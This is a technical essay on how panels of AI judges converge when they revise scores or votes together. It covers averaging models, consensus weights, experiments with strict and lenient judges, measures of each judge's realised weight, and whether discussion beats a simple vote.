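If all judges have equal influence, averaging leaves the panel's mean score where it started. With labels instead of scores, a small majority can grow into a near-unanimous one even then. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, describes this with a model from the physics of magnets. Let m be the share of agents who choose one option minus the share who choose the other. For a large group of identical agents,

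m(t+1) = tanh(k m(t) + b)

Here b is a bias that all the agents share. The number k rises with the agents' tendency to conform and the number of peers each one sees, and falls with the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Near zero, tanh is almost a straight line of slope 1, so a small lead is multiplied by about k each round. Farther from zero, tanh levels off at −1 and 1.

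With k = 0.5 and no bias, a split of 55 to 45 (m = 0.1) shrinks toward an even split. With k = 2, m rises over five rounds to 0.20, 0.38, 0.64, 0.85 and 0.94, at which point 97% of the agents make the same choice. When k is above 1, even a slight bias can start this shift toward one option and determine which option wins.

Okawa tested the idea on 11 models with tasks that have no right answer, such as choosing between the symbols O and I, and adjusted the models' bias directly. At low temperatures, weak biases grew into near-unanimous choices, while higher temperatures suppressed the effect. In more realistic tasks, including giving investment advice and comparing AI answers, groups at a temperature of 0.1 settled on a biased choice within one or two rounds. Groups of three different models agreed less strongly than groups of three copies of the same model, with m between −0.5 and 0.2 instead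 of −0.7 and 0.5, and agreement was also weaker when agents saw fewer peers. So when judges share labels, the graph can affect where a panel ends up because it sets how many peers each judge reads.

### Could a shared prior explain the pattern?

A shared prior would explain why the speed at which the models converge depends on W but the verdict they reach does not. This is an inference from several studies, none of which tests it directly.

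A weak pull toward the same score in every judge speeds up agreement only a little but gradually erases the effect of the first scores, as the section on anchoring showed. Such a pull, toward the models' prior leanings on Bitcoin and veganism, could be enough to produce Yazici and colleagues' results. With a second eigenvalue of 0.8 and a pull of 3% per round, disagreement would halve every 2.7 rounds instead of every 3.1 without the pull, a difference that is easy to miss in noisy averages. Over 80 rounds, the same pull would remove 91% of the effect of the starting mean.

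*Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Akbar, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a demonstration. Each agent's opinion was a number kept outside the language model, and a program updated it by a rule close to averaging. The model only turned that number into a comment and converted other agents' comments back into numbers. With 20 easily swayed agents and a starting mean of 0.50, opinions converged with all four models tested, to 0.50 with GPT-5.4, 0.44 with GPT-5.4 mini, 0.15 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.01 with Llama 4 Scout.

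Listeners' readings of the comments correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 with the speakers' beliefs, but when the errors leaned to one side, they added up over the rounds. The policy under discussion was invented, so the models should have had no strong opinion of it. A shared bias in how models write or read comments is apparently enough to change where the group ends up, even when the models update soundly.

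The prior can't explain everything, because it doesn't account for escapes that run against a model's own drift or for weights that change with the speaker. In Yazici and colleagues' experiments, the agents may instead have dropped their assigned roles. If they did, the group's mean should jump in the first round or two and then stay put. If the prior exerts a steady pull, the mean should keep moving slowly toward the same number long after the agents agree. Somebody could check this in the public dataset.

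### The graph test has not had its own experiment

No published experiment seems to have used real language models to compare panels with and without a spanning root, or cyclic panels with aperiodic ones. Two recent studies come fairly close.

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, asked 15 copies of a small Llama model to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50. Each agent saw every other agent's last number and was prompted to move toward the bulk of them. With no faulty agents, all 15 ended on the same number in 60% to 90% of trials, depending on the settings. So a graph that easily passes the test does not guarantee exact agreement, although a trial counted as a failure if even one agent was off by one. When the program hid the six highest and six lowest numbers from each agent, the group agreed in all ten trials.

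*Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann, 2026) describes games in which 36 agents tried to agree on red or blue, with half earning more from red and half from blue. ChatGPT 5.6-sol agents agreed in 129 of 180 games. But they never agreed when the graph consisted of nine tight groups of four with single links between neighbouring groups, and they could see their neighbours' colours but not send messages. That graph has a spanning root, so averaging judges would have agreed eventually. Agents who follow the majority around them can stay divided, because neighbours in their own group always outnumber the neighbour in the next.

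Yazici and colleagues' dataset may contain some panels with no root. They drew most of their graphs by including each possible arrow with a probability between 0.15 and 0.35. At 0.15, there is about a 23% chance that at least two of 20 agents hear from no other agent. Each such agent is a closed group, and a graph with two closed groups has no root. Over the whole range the chance is about 3%, which would mean a dozen or two rootless graphs among the 764 experiments, unless the code discarded them. The dataset has no cyclic panels, because every agent saw its own last message.

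A direct experiment would need only six judges in two trios, with made-up first scores of 0.9 for one trio and 0.3 for the other. In each of four graphs, every judge reads exactly two peers:

| Graph | Own last score shown? | Prediction under averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Each judge reads the other two in its trio | Yes | The trios stay at 0.9 and 0.3 |
| The same, but one judge in the second trio reads a member of the first in place of a colleague | Yes | All six end at 0.9 |
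| Each judge reads two members of the other trio | No | The trios swap scores forever |
| Each judge reads two members of the other trio | Yes | All six agree |

The final gap alone would be hard to interpret because all six judges read the same work. The separate trios might well agree because the work is plainly good, or because they share a prior. A cleaner test would measure the first trio's influence on the second. The experimenter would repeat each run with the first trio starting at 0.5 instead of 0.9 and see how far the second trio's final scores change. With separate trios, any change can only be noise. With the one-way link, the scores should fall by 0.4 if the judges average. For the cyclic graph, the experimenter would check whether each trio's mean alternates between odd and even rounds, and for how long. A pull toward the judges' own view of the work would probably damp the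 swings.

### A test for one's own judges

A designer can use the grid in *Network Topology Does Not Matter* without waiting for that experiment, because the grid works with any judge that can read a score and return one.

1. Choose about 20 pieces of work of the kind the panel will judge, from poor to excellent.
2. For each piece, show the judge an "own" last score of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 and a peer's score from the same list, in exactly the format the real panel uses. Ask for a revised score.
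3. Run a control with the same five own scores and no peer, asking only for a fresh look.
4. Repeat everything three times, because a judge may answer the same prompt differently.

This takes (25 + 5) × 20 × 3 = 1,800 calls per judge. The realised weight, corrected for the judge's own drift, is

(score with peer − score in the control) / (peer's score − own score)

Suppose a judge at 0.4 sees a peer's score of 0.8 and moves to 0.46. The uncorrected weight is 0.06/0.4 = 0.15. But in the control, where the judge sees no peer score, it drops from 0.4 to 0.34. Seeing the peer's score therefore raised the judge's score by 0.12, and the corrected weight is 0.12/0.4 = 0.30.

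The control also reveals a prior, p, toward which the judge moves its score. Suppose the same judge, which went from 0.4 to 0.34, goes from 0.8 to 0.66 in the control. A difference of 0.4 between its starting scores has shrunk to 0.32, so it puts 80% of the weight on its starting score and 20% on the prior. Solving 0.34 = 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 p gives p = 0.1. If every judge on the panel behaves this way, they will agree and then move together toward 0.1, closing a fifth of the remaining distance each round. The panel should then stop after a round or two, or leave the averaging to a program. The calculation has to be done separately for each piece of work, because a judge that gives bad essays 0.1 and good ones 0.9 in the control is correctly responding to their quality.

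The rest of the grid shows whether a single weight describes the judge across all the scores. If the corrected weight falls as the peer's score gets further from the judge's, the judge discounts distant scores, and the panel may split on some answers. If the weight is larger for lower peer scores than for higher ones, the harsher judges will have more influence than W suggests. If it is often below 0 or above 1, the judge isn't averaging. The cells where peer and judge already agree test whether the judge treats agreement as new evidence, which averaging can't represent. It does so if it moves from 0.7 to 0.8 when it is shown another 0.7, while the control stays at 0.7.

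Corrected weights are less reliable when the distance is small. If the noise in each answer has a standard deviation of 0.05, the noise in the difference between two answers has a standard deviation of 0.07. Dividing by the distance gives an error in a single corrected weight of 0.35 at a distance of 0.2 and 0.09 at a distance of 0.8. It is better to average over many pieces of work and to rely more on the cells with larger distances.

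Made-up scores without reasons can only measure the pull of the number. A second grid, in which the peer's score comes with a written rationale, shows how much the argument adds, and including a few deliberately bad rationales shows whether the judge can tell good arguments from bad ones. The last step is to use the measured weights to predict some real discussions. The predictions should beat two simple forecasts, one in which no judge moves and one in which every judge moves straight to the mean. If they don't, the measured W is of little use for that panel.

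## Experiments in which AI judges revise their scores together

In 2023, *ChatEval* gave its judges different personas, and their discussion worked less well when every judge had the same role description. Later systems have also assigned roles. A role can define what a judge looks for or how harshly it marks.

Harrasse and colleagues gave their jurors personas, such as a retired ethics professor and a technology entrepreneur, that told them what to look for. On MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, the personas raised a five-member jury's agreement with human preferences from 81.3% to 85.1%, but the jurors never read one another's verdicts. Song and colleagues gave two judges opposite instructions about how harshly to score and had them revise their scores together, which is much closer to peer averaging.

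### A strict judge and a lenient judge

Song and colleagues had pairs of AI judges score 600 Korean essays on three criteria and 700 summaries of news articles on four, using whole numbers from 1 to 5. Human raters had already scored all of these texts. Each pair was two copies of one of six models. One copy was prompted to assume that the text had flaws, and the other to give credit where it could. The copies first scored each text separately, then exchanged scores and reasons for four rounds. The pair's result was the mean of the two final scores.

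The prompts also had each judge review its own last scores, so both judges are roots with loops, and averaging would bring their scores together. The judges nearly agreed, ending 0.176 apart on essays and 0.076 apart on summaries. In the version with hidden numbers, the gaps were 0.385 and 0.224.

The table gives the results for the condition in which the numbers were visible. "Error" is the root-mean-square distance from the human scores, a measure that gives extra weight to large misses.

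| Model | Essays: final gap | Essays: error, one judge | Essays: error, pair | Summaries: final gap | Summaries: error, one judge | Summaries: error, pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.213 | 0.518 | 1.207 | 0.124 | 1.093 | 1.664 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.560 | 0.599 | 0.600 | 0.067 | 0.460 | 0.469 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.170 | 0.643 | 0.922 | 0.031 | 0.575 | 0.490 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.093 | 0.528 | 0.526 | 0.037 | 0.414 | 0.457 |
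| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.021 | 0.640 | 1.077 | 0.051 | 0.750 | 0.831 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.002 | 0.938 | 1.281 | 0.145 | 0.799 | 0.969 |

On essays, the Qwen3.5 9B judges started 1.00 apart, were 0.09 apart after one revision and gave almost the same scores after two. The Gemma 3 4B judges stayed about 0.6 apart throughout, although the same model's judges nearly agreed on summaries. Whole-number scores may partly explain the lasting gap, because rounding can keep two judges one mark apart. The prompts also told the judges to keep their scores if they found the other's case unpersuasive.

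Closer agreement did not mean smaller errors. The Qwen3.5 27B judges agreed most closely on essays but ended furthest from the human scores, while the Gemma 3 4B judges, which never agreed, had the second-smallest error.

Averaged over the six models, the different set-ups compare as follows:

| Set-up | Essays: mean score | Essays: error | Summaries: mean score | Summaries: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
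| Human raters | 3.486 | | 4.285 | |
| One judge | 3.345 | 0.644 | 3.935 | 0.682 |
| Lenient judge alone | 3.572 | 0.582 | 4.228 | 0.498 |
| Strict judge alone | 2.733 | 0.973 | 3.672 | 0.884 |
| Two neutral judges | 3.249 | 0.733 | 3.964 | 0.687 |
| Strict and lenient pair | 2.900 | 0.935 | 3.831 | 0.813 |
| The same pair, numbers hidden | 2.767 | 1.040 | 3.667 | 0.994 |

The strict and lenient pair did worse than one judge on both tasks. Its scores were too low, and its rank correlation with the human scores was also lower, at 0.424 on essays and 0.409 on summaries, compared with 0.504 and 0.458 for the single judge. The low scores alone don't explain this, because lowering every score by the same amount would leave the rank correlation unchanged. The lenient judge alone had the smallest error, but that may only reflect generous human raters, since it ranked the work slightly less well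 than the single judge. The single judge was probably a weaker baseline on summaries because its prompt for that task asked for a "strict and consistent" evaluator.

The result for two neutral judges is harder to explain. They were copies of one model with the same prompt, and the researchers set the temperature to zero, so their first scores should have been almost identical. Averaging would then have barely changed the scores. Yet on essays their rank correlation was only 0.451. The neutral prompt differed from the single judge's prompt, so either the wording or the discussion could be responsible. Running the neutral prompt without discussion would help separate the two effects.

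### How much weight the strict judge had

Song and colleagues mainly claim that the strict judge dominates "beyond averaging". On essays, the strict judge alone scored 0.754 below the human raters on average, and the lenient judge alone scored 0.086 above them. The midpoint is 0.334 below the human raters, but the pair ended 0.589 below them.

This rules out equal averaging. It doesn't rule out averaging with unequal weights, because −0.589 still lies between the two judges' own shifts. If the strict judge's first score has weight w in the result, then

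w × (−0.754) + (1 − w) × 0.086 = −0.589

which gives w = 0.675/0.840 = 0.80. On summaries the shifts are −0.613 for the strict judge, −0.057 for the lenient one and −0.454 for the pair, so w is 0.397/0.556 = 0.71.

In a panel of two, the tree formula makes each judge's consensus weight proportional to the weight the other judge gives it. The lenient judge would therefore have to give the strict one about four times as much weight as it gets back. If it gives 0.4 and gets 0.1, the judges would move from average first scores of 3.57 and 2.73 to 2.94 and 2.89 after four rounds. Their mean would be 2.91, close to the 2.90 Song and colleagues report.

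The instructions may have caused some of this imbalance. Under the essay prompts, the lenient judge had to lower any score it had given without evidence, but the strict judge only had permission ("may") to raise a score that was too harsh. The summary prompts gave both judges a direct instruction, and the implied weight on the strict judge is lower with those prompts.

Results from pairs of different models also suggest that the strict judge had more influence. The error on essays was 1.143 when Qwen3.5 9B was the strict judge and Gemma 3 27B the lenient one, and 0.746 when the roles were reversed. Alone in the strict role, Qwen had an error of 1.055 and Gemma 0.584, so the pair did worse when its strict judge was the model that was less accurate in that role.

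However, a mean over six models can hide a pair whose judges did not average their scores. When two judges average, both new scores lie between the old ones, so the pair's mean can move by at most half the amount by which the gap shrinks. On essays, the Gemma 3 4B pair's gap was never above 0.62 and ended at 0.56, so averaging could have moved the mean by at most about 0.03. The mean rose by 0.11, from 3.50 to 3.61, so both judges must have raised their scores, which averaging can't explain. The GPT-4o mini pair's mean fell from 3.08 to 2.45, and its judges ended 0.213 apart, so averaging could account for the fall only if they started at least 1.47 apart.

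The runs with hidden scores are stronger evidence against averaging than the result that Song and colleagues emphasise. On essays, the two judges' mean score was 2.767 and the gap between them was 0.385. If the strict judge still gave the lower score on nearly every item, its average fell from 2.73 to about 2.57 on essays and from 3.67 to about 3.56 on summaries. That would mean it became stricter after reading a more lenient judge's reasons. It may have been reacting against those reasons, or it may lower its scores whenever a strict prompt asks it to look again.

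### What the scores from each round would decide

With both judges' scores from every round, we could test these explanations item by item:

- If the weights are fixed, 0.8 times the strict score plus 0.2 times the lenient score stays constant on essays, apart from rounding. The plain mean falls only while the gap is closing.
- If the mean keeps falling after the judges have met, something other than averaging is pulling both of them down. The Qwen pairs are the best place to look, because they had almost met after one revision, while the error on essays generally kept rising in later rounds.
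- If both judges give a criterion a 3, averaging leaves both at 3. Rounding can't excuse any other outcome.

Song and colleagues had no judge revise without a peer, so the scores alone can't separate a peer's influence from a judge's own drift. Such drift can be large. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave five GPT-4o agents exam questions on which they disagreed. In 37% of cases, an agent changed its answer after reconsidering it without any information from the others. In 29.3% of the cases where the agent had kept its answer, it switched to a peer's answer after seeing what the peers had chosen.

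Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, had judges rate the same answer twice, once by itself and once alongside comments that several people had supposedly made about the question. Rating the answer by itself is a control that would also suit judging panels. The comments moved different judges' ratings in opposite directions. They were not other judges' scores, but the result is a reason to measure each judge separately instead of assuming that all judges move toward what they read.

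Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, propose two measures that need only the positions from each round and a rating of each agent's reasoning. The first measures how unequal the agents' influence is. It counts how often others move closer to each agent's last position, giving more credit to well-argued moves, and then compares the agents' totals. The score runs from 0, when all agents have equal influence, to 1, when one agent has all of it. A split of 80% to 20% between two judges would score 0.28. The measure also credits a peer with moves that a judge would have made anyway.

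The other measure divides the largest one-round fall in disagreement by the total fall, and a high ratio suggests premature agreement. The ratio would be about 0.91 for the Qwen3.5 9B judges on essays. But two judges that each give the other's score nearly half the weight would produce the same ratio, so a high ratio may only mean that the judges average quickly.

### Three examiners and one revision

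A set of real exams gives a rough estimate of realised weights for larger models. In *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026) had Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 mark the oral exams of 36 students at New York University on a scale from 0 to 20. Each model marked the transcript alone, then read the other two models' complete marks and reasons, with the models' names removed, and revised its own marks once. The table compares how far each model's class average moved with how far it had started from the mean of the other two.

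| Judge | First average | Mean of the other two | Move | Realised weight on the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 16.3 | 13.35 | −1.3 | 0.44 |
| Claude | 13.0 | 15.0 | +0.9 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5 | 13.7 | 14.65 | +0.3 | 0.32 |

All three weights are between 0 and 1 and fairly similar, as they would be if the models averaged each other's scores. But the weights describe class averages, and the models could have behaved very differently on individual students.

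Ipeirotis and Rizakos argue that the models revised their marks on the merits instead of averaging them, because Gemini, the most lenient model, moved furthest. But Gemini also started furthest from the other two, so it would have moved furthest under averaging too, and it covered no larger a share of the distance than Claude did. The mean of the three class averages hardly changed, from 14.33 to 14.30, so averaging the first marks would have given almost the same class average. Nobody had told these models to be strict or lenient, which may be why the overall average barely moved in either direction.

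After the revision, Gemini's average was 1.08 points above Claude's, compared with 3.25 before. In a second class of 37 students, the difference fell from 1.97 to 0.38. Ipeirotis and Rizakos conclude that each model's bias survives discussion as a stable offset. One revision can't show this, because averaging alone would also leave part of the gap after one round. If every judge gives a weight of 0.45 to the mean of the other two judges' marks and 0.55 to its own current mark, the first class's gap would shrink to about 0.34 in a second round. If each judge instead gives the 0.55 to its first mark every time, the gap would widen again to about 1.5. A second revision would therefore be a simple way to test which rule fits the judges better.

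The discussion made the marks more consistent. The share of criteria on which all three models gave the same mark rose from 29% to 74% in the first class and from 49% to 86% in the second. It is unclear whether the marks also became more accurate. The course instructor, who also marked the first class, was initially about as lenient as Gemini but accepted most of the lower marks after reading the stricter models' evidence.

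### Fifty judges on a ring

Hirota, Kanna and colleagues (2026), in *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels*, compared two networks of the same judges, which differed in whose scores each judge saw. Fifty copies of GPT-5 mini scored short passages about a lighthouse from 1 to 100, after the program had given them first impressions spread evenly over the scale. In each round, a judge saw its own last score and those of 14 others, without reasons. In one version, the judges formed a ring and each saw the scores of the seven nearest judges on either side. In the other, the program rewired the links at random, but every judge still saw 14 others.

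The researchers measured how closely each judge agreed with those it saw, on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference between the best-matched and worst-matched judges was 0.13 smaller on the rewired graph. Averaging predicts such an advantage. If judges gave half the weight to their own scores and split the rest equally among the 14 judges they saw, disagreement would halve every two or three rounds on a typical rewired graph and about every 8.8 rounds on the ring, where the judges would still agree eventually.

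When Hirota and colleagues used times of day instead of scores, the agents in the ring did not agree. They estimated when an event had peaked, and the prompt asked them to give equal weight to their own last estimate and their neighbours'. GPT-5 mini followed this closely at low and medium reasoning effort, with fitted weights of 0.47 and 0.49 on the neighbours. In all 20 of these runs, neighbours ended with similar times, but the panel's estimates spread around the whole clock. The agents agreed in all 25 of the main runs on rewired graphs.

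This doesn't contradict DeGroot's theorem, which is about numbers on a line. The researchers had arranged the starting times in order around the ring. An agent at noon whose neighbours are at 11 and 1 is already at their average, and every other agent on the ring is likewise at the average of its own neighbours. Scores from 0 to 1 can't form such a circle, because they always have a highest and a lowest, which averaging pulls inward. The graph test is therefore unreliable for judges that report a time of day, a compass direction or anything else that wraps around.

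### Judges who vote until they agree

Hu and colleagues studied judges that choose an answer instead of giving a score. Seven copies of one model judged each item, read one another's verdicts and reasoning, and judged again for up to ten rounds. On JudgeBench, a benchmark of paired answers, the seven judges were usually either all correct or all incorrect by the second round.

If every judge simply adopted the majority's choice, the discussion would return the same verdict as an immediate vote. Apart from sampling noise, any difference in accuracy comes from judges who didn't adopt it. Discussion beat the vote in 15 of 22 combinations of model and benchmark, lost in six and tied in one. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained on all six benchmarks. Its largest gain was on LLMBar, which tests whether a judge can tell which answer follows an instruction. Its accuracy there rose from 77.75% to 81.83%.

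Smaller models sometimes lost more than that. On sports questions from BIG-Bench, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 81.80% to 74.00% and Qwen2.5 7B from 76.60% to 72.20%. Most of the other differences are smaller than the reported margins of error. Hu and colleagues' proof that discussion beats voting assumes, among other things, that the judges' responses are independent given how they understand the task. Seven copies of a model that read each other's answers are unlikely to satisfy that assumption.

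Who gives way may depend on more than the size of the majority. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had panels of three to seven AI judges read a debate between two copies of a stronger model and then deliberate. When all the judges were the same model, minority judges who were right gave up their answer more often than minority judges who were wrong corrected theirs, even when the judges who were right had reported more confidence. In panels of different models, minority judges who were wrong changed their answer more often than those who were right.

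To save rounds, Hu and colleagues also designed a stopping rule that looks at a whole batch of items at once. After each round, it works as follows:

1. For every item, count how many of the seven judges are correct.
2. Fit a curve to these counts. The curve is a mixture of two beta-binomial distributions, each of which describes the number of heads in seven tosses of a coin whose bias varies from item to item. Two of them are needed because the panel gets some items mostly right and others mostly wrong.
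3. From the fit, estimate how the chance that a judge is correct varies across items, as a cumulative distribution F_t.
4. Find the largest vertical distance between this distribution and the one from the previous round, D_t = max |F_t − F_{t−1}|. Stop when D_t has been below 0.05 for two rounds in a row.

The rule stopped most debates after four to seven rounds, and accuracy was at most about one point lower than after all ten. For Gemini, however, the rule took four to eight rounds, and always stopping after three gave accuracy within about 0.6 points of the rule's on every benchmark.

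The larger problem is that the first step needs the correct answers. A panel judging new work doesn't have them, so such a panel can't use the rule as written. A designer could run the rule on a labelled sample and then use the same number of rounds for everything else. Or the program could count how many judges choose the first of two answers, which doesn't require knowing the correct one.

Either count can miss changes that cancel out. If the judges go from all right to all wrong on ten items and the reverse on ten others, the distribution stays the same and D_t is zero. A program should also record how many individual verdicts changed in the last round.

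## Whether a shared verdict is more accurate than a vote

A program can average the judges' first scores, or count their first votes, without any discussion. Further rounds are worthwhile only if they add something to that result. They can change how much each judge's score counts toward the verdict, and if the judges read one another's reasons, they can also bring in evidence that most judges missed at first.

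### What averaging does to error

Suppose that each judge's first score is the true score plus an error, and that the errors are independent, with mean zero and variance σ². The panel's final score is an average with weights π, so the variance of its error is

σ² × Σ πᵢ²

For A, B and C, whose consensus weights are 15/43, 20/43 and 8/43, the shared verdict has a variance of 0.373σ². The plain mean of their first scores has a variance of 0.333σ², so discussion makes the verdict slightly less accurate. No weight matrix can give a lower variance than the plain mean here, because equal weights have the smallest possible sum of squares.

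Each judge still improves. After one round, A's variance falls from σ² to (0.6² + 0.4²)σ² = 0.52σ². Someone who compared A's scores before and after would conclude that discussion helps, but a program could have achieved a variance of 0.333σ² before the first round by averaging the judges' initial scores.

AI judges often make the same mistakes. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance becomes

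σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) Σ πᵢ²)

| Panel | Variance with independent errors | Variance with ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1.000σ² | 1.000σ² |
| A, B and C after consensus | 0.373σ² | 0.686σ² |
| Plain mean of 3 judges | 0.333σ² | 0.667σ² |
| Plain mean of 12 judges | 0.083σ² | 0.542σ² |
| Plain mean of 101 judges | 0.010σ² | 0.505σ² |

If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the panel's average error can't fall below 0.5σ², where σ² is the variance of one judge's error. Even a very large panel is therefore no more accurate than the average of two independent judges. Averaging also doesn't reduce a bias that all the judges share.

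Unequal weights can help if the judges differ in accuracy. If their errors are independent, the best weights are proportional to 1/variance. In the example, B has the largest share, and the consensus is more accurate than the plain mean if B's error variance is less than about 63% of the others'. If C is the more accurate judge instead, discussion makes the verdict less accurate than the plain mean, because C has the smallest share.

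### Large panels and lasting influence

Golub and Jackson asked when a growing group of averagers would find the truth. Their agents start with independent beliefs between 0 and 1, each with the true value as its mean and a variance above a fixed floor. Golub and Jackson call a sequence of ever larger networks "wise" if the final beliefs converge to the true value, and prove that this happens exactly when the largest consensus weight tends to zero.

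In the variance formula, Σ πᵢ² can't exceed the largest weight because the weights sum to 1, so the verdict's variance approaches zero if the largest weight does as the group grows. If one member's weight stays above some c > 0 however many others join, that member's error alone adds at least c² times its own variance to the verdict's variance.

Suppose 100 members each give half their weight to a chair and half to themselves, while the chair keeps half and splits the rest equally among the members. The chair's share of the verdict is one half, regardless of the number of members. With independent errors, the verdict's variance is 0.2525σ², about the same as for a plain mean of four judges.

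A small group can do the same damage as a chair. Golub and Jackson show that a growing society fails to reach the truth exactly when some group within it stops growing but keeps at least a fixed minimum of everybody else's attention, directly or through others. They also find that whether a society learns the truth is unrelated to how quickly it agrees, so a designer cannot infer accuracy from fast convergence.

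The theorem requires the judges' errors to be independent, but copies of one model make correlated errors. Vanishing influence then removes only the part of the error that differs between judges.

### Counting the same evidence again

In *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003) model people who don't account for repetition in what they hear. A person's influence then depends on how well connected they are as well as on their accuracy.

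For example, suppose that A, B and C are equally accurate and give equal weight to every score they see, including their own. A and C each see only B's score besides their own, while B sees all three. Averaging makes sense in the first round because every score they see is new evidence. A's new score is then half A and half B, and B's is a third from each judge. In the second round, A averages these two scores and ends with 5/12 from A, 5/12 from B and 1/6 from C. Two-thirds of B's new score came from A's and B's original scores, which A had already counted. If they continue, the final shares are 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7, so B counts 1.5 times as much as either of the others, even though all three are equally accurate.

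Golub and Jackson report that DeMarzo and colleagues prove that a panel of fixed size makes the best use of its information only if the weights meet an exact condition, which a slight change in the weights can break. Golub and Jackson's own standard is easier to meet because it requires only that the shared verdict approach the truth as the panel grows.

With access to the method B used to form its new score, A could avoid the repetition. It could multiply B's new score by three and subtract A's and B's first scores to get C's first score. A could then take the plain mean of all three first scores and stop averaging.

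Bayesian judges make this kind of inference. In *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982), the economists John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis considered two people who share a prior and take turns announcing their probability for an event. If there are only finitely many things each person could have observed, they agree after finitely many announcements.

An example with two judges, A and B, shows how this differs from averaging. An answer contains exactly one of nine equally likely faults, numbered 1 to 9, and it should fail only if the fault is number 3 or 4. Judge A's check shows whether the fault is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Judge B's check shows whether it is in 1–4, in 5–8, or is number 9. Each judge knows how the other's check works but not its result. The fault is number 1.

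1. A knows that the fault is 1, 2 or 3, and reports a 1/3 chance that the answer should fail.
2. B knows that it is 1, 2, 3 or 4, and reports 1/2.
3. A learns nothing useful from this and reports 1/3 again.
4. B now rules out fault 4. With that fault, A's check would have left 4, 5 and 6, B's report would have excluded 5 and 6, and A would have reported 1. So B also reports 1/3.

Averaging would have ended between 1/3 and 1/2. B instead moves all the way to 1/3, the answer A and B would have reached by pooling their evidence. A's second report mattered even though it gave the same number as the first. But B can make this inference only because B knows exactly how A's check works, and one language model rarely knows that about another.

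### Does respect for peers require more rounds?

Keith Lehrer and the mathematician Carl Wagner defended repeated averaging on principle in *Rational Consensus in Science and Society* (1981). They argued that if I respect your opinion but keep my own unchanged, I contradict myself, because I am treating yours as worth nothing. If we still disagree after one round of averaging and I still respect your opinion, the same argument applies, and we should keep averaging until we agree.

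One reply is that a judge who refuses a second round of averaging doesn't give the others zero weight. The first average already weighted their opinions, and a second may count the same evidence twice. Lehrer and Wagner can answer that a judge's revised opinion adds new information about how far that judge trusts the others. Their answer is strongest on a sparse graph, where A can learn about C's score from B's revised one. If all the judges have read all the first scores, later rounds add only their opinions of one another.

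Another reply is that the argument from respect shows at most that a peer's weight should be positive, while the verdict depends on how large that weight is. A designer who has measured the judges' accuracy can set π directly and skip the rounds of averaging.

Averaging may also be the wrong way to combine the judges' findings. If two judges each score an answer 0.4 because each found a different fault, the right score is probably below 0.4, but their average stays at 0.4 however many rounds they run.

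### When accurate judges move less

Human groups sometimes become more accurate after exchanging estimates. *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) found that this happened in networks where everybody was equally well connected. People with accurate first estimates tended to revise them less, so they pulled the group's mean toward the truth.

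Averaging can give judges exactly the weights that are best when their errors are independent. Suppose all the judges see one another's scores, and each gives its peers a total weight proportional to its own error variance, split equally among them. Then π W = π implies that a judge's share times its variance is the same for every judge, so the shares are proportional to 1/variance.

For example, one judge might have an error variance of 0.25σ² and two others σ² each. If they give away weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 respectively, their shares of the verdict are 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6, and its variance is 0.167σ², compared with 0.25σ² for the plain mean. No judge has to identify the best one, as long as each has a roughly accurate estimate of its own reliability.

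AI judges in the minority don't reliably hold out better when they are right than when they are wrong. In Carro and colleagues' panels, they did so only when the judges were different models.

The evidence from people is mixed as well. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants in 99 groups. They modelled the group's estimate as

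ω × (one member's estimate) + (1 − ω) × (the group's mean)

where ω measures how centralised influence is. Most of the tasks had a long upper tail, with a few people guessing far too high. In such tasks, groups were more likely to improve after interacting, and centralised influence went with smaller errors. When the first estimates looked more like a normal distribution, decentralised influence did better.

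A few wild guesses can ruin a mean, but a randomly chosen central member is unlikely to be one of the wild guessers. This advantage should mostly disappear for judges who score from 0 to 1, since no score can be wildly large. A designer worried about one stray judge can take the median, which doesn't require the judges to discuss their scores.

### What reasons can add

Suppose an answer has a fatal flaw, and each of five judges has an independent 30% chance of spotting it. A majority spots it only 16% of the time, but at least one judge spots it 83% of the time. If that judge explains the flaw and the others recognise it as real, discussion could raise the panel's success rate to 83%.

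The same openness to objections is dangerous when the answer is sound. If each of five judges independently has a 10% chance of imagining a flaw, a majority will do so less than 1% of the time, but at least one will do so 41% of the time. A panel that believes every objection would therefore fail a good answer 41% of the time. The value of discussion depends on whether judges can tell a real fault from an imagined one, which is easier for a wrong sum or a missing citation than for a complaint about tone.

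### Debate or vote

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, tested whether discussion improves on a vote. Five copies of a model answered questions from seven benchmarks, and the researchers compared a majority vote on the first answers with a vote after several rounds of debate. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, for two small, older models.

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
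|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Vote on the first answers | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Everyone hears everyone, 2 rounds | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Everyone hears everyone, 5 rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |
| Sparse links, 2 rounds | 73.3 | 69.9 |
| Sparse links, 5 rounds | 71.6 | 67.5 |
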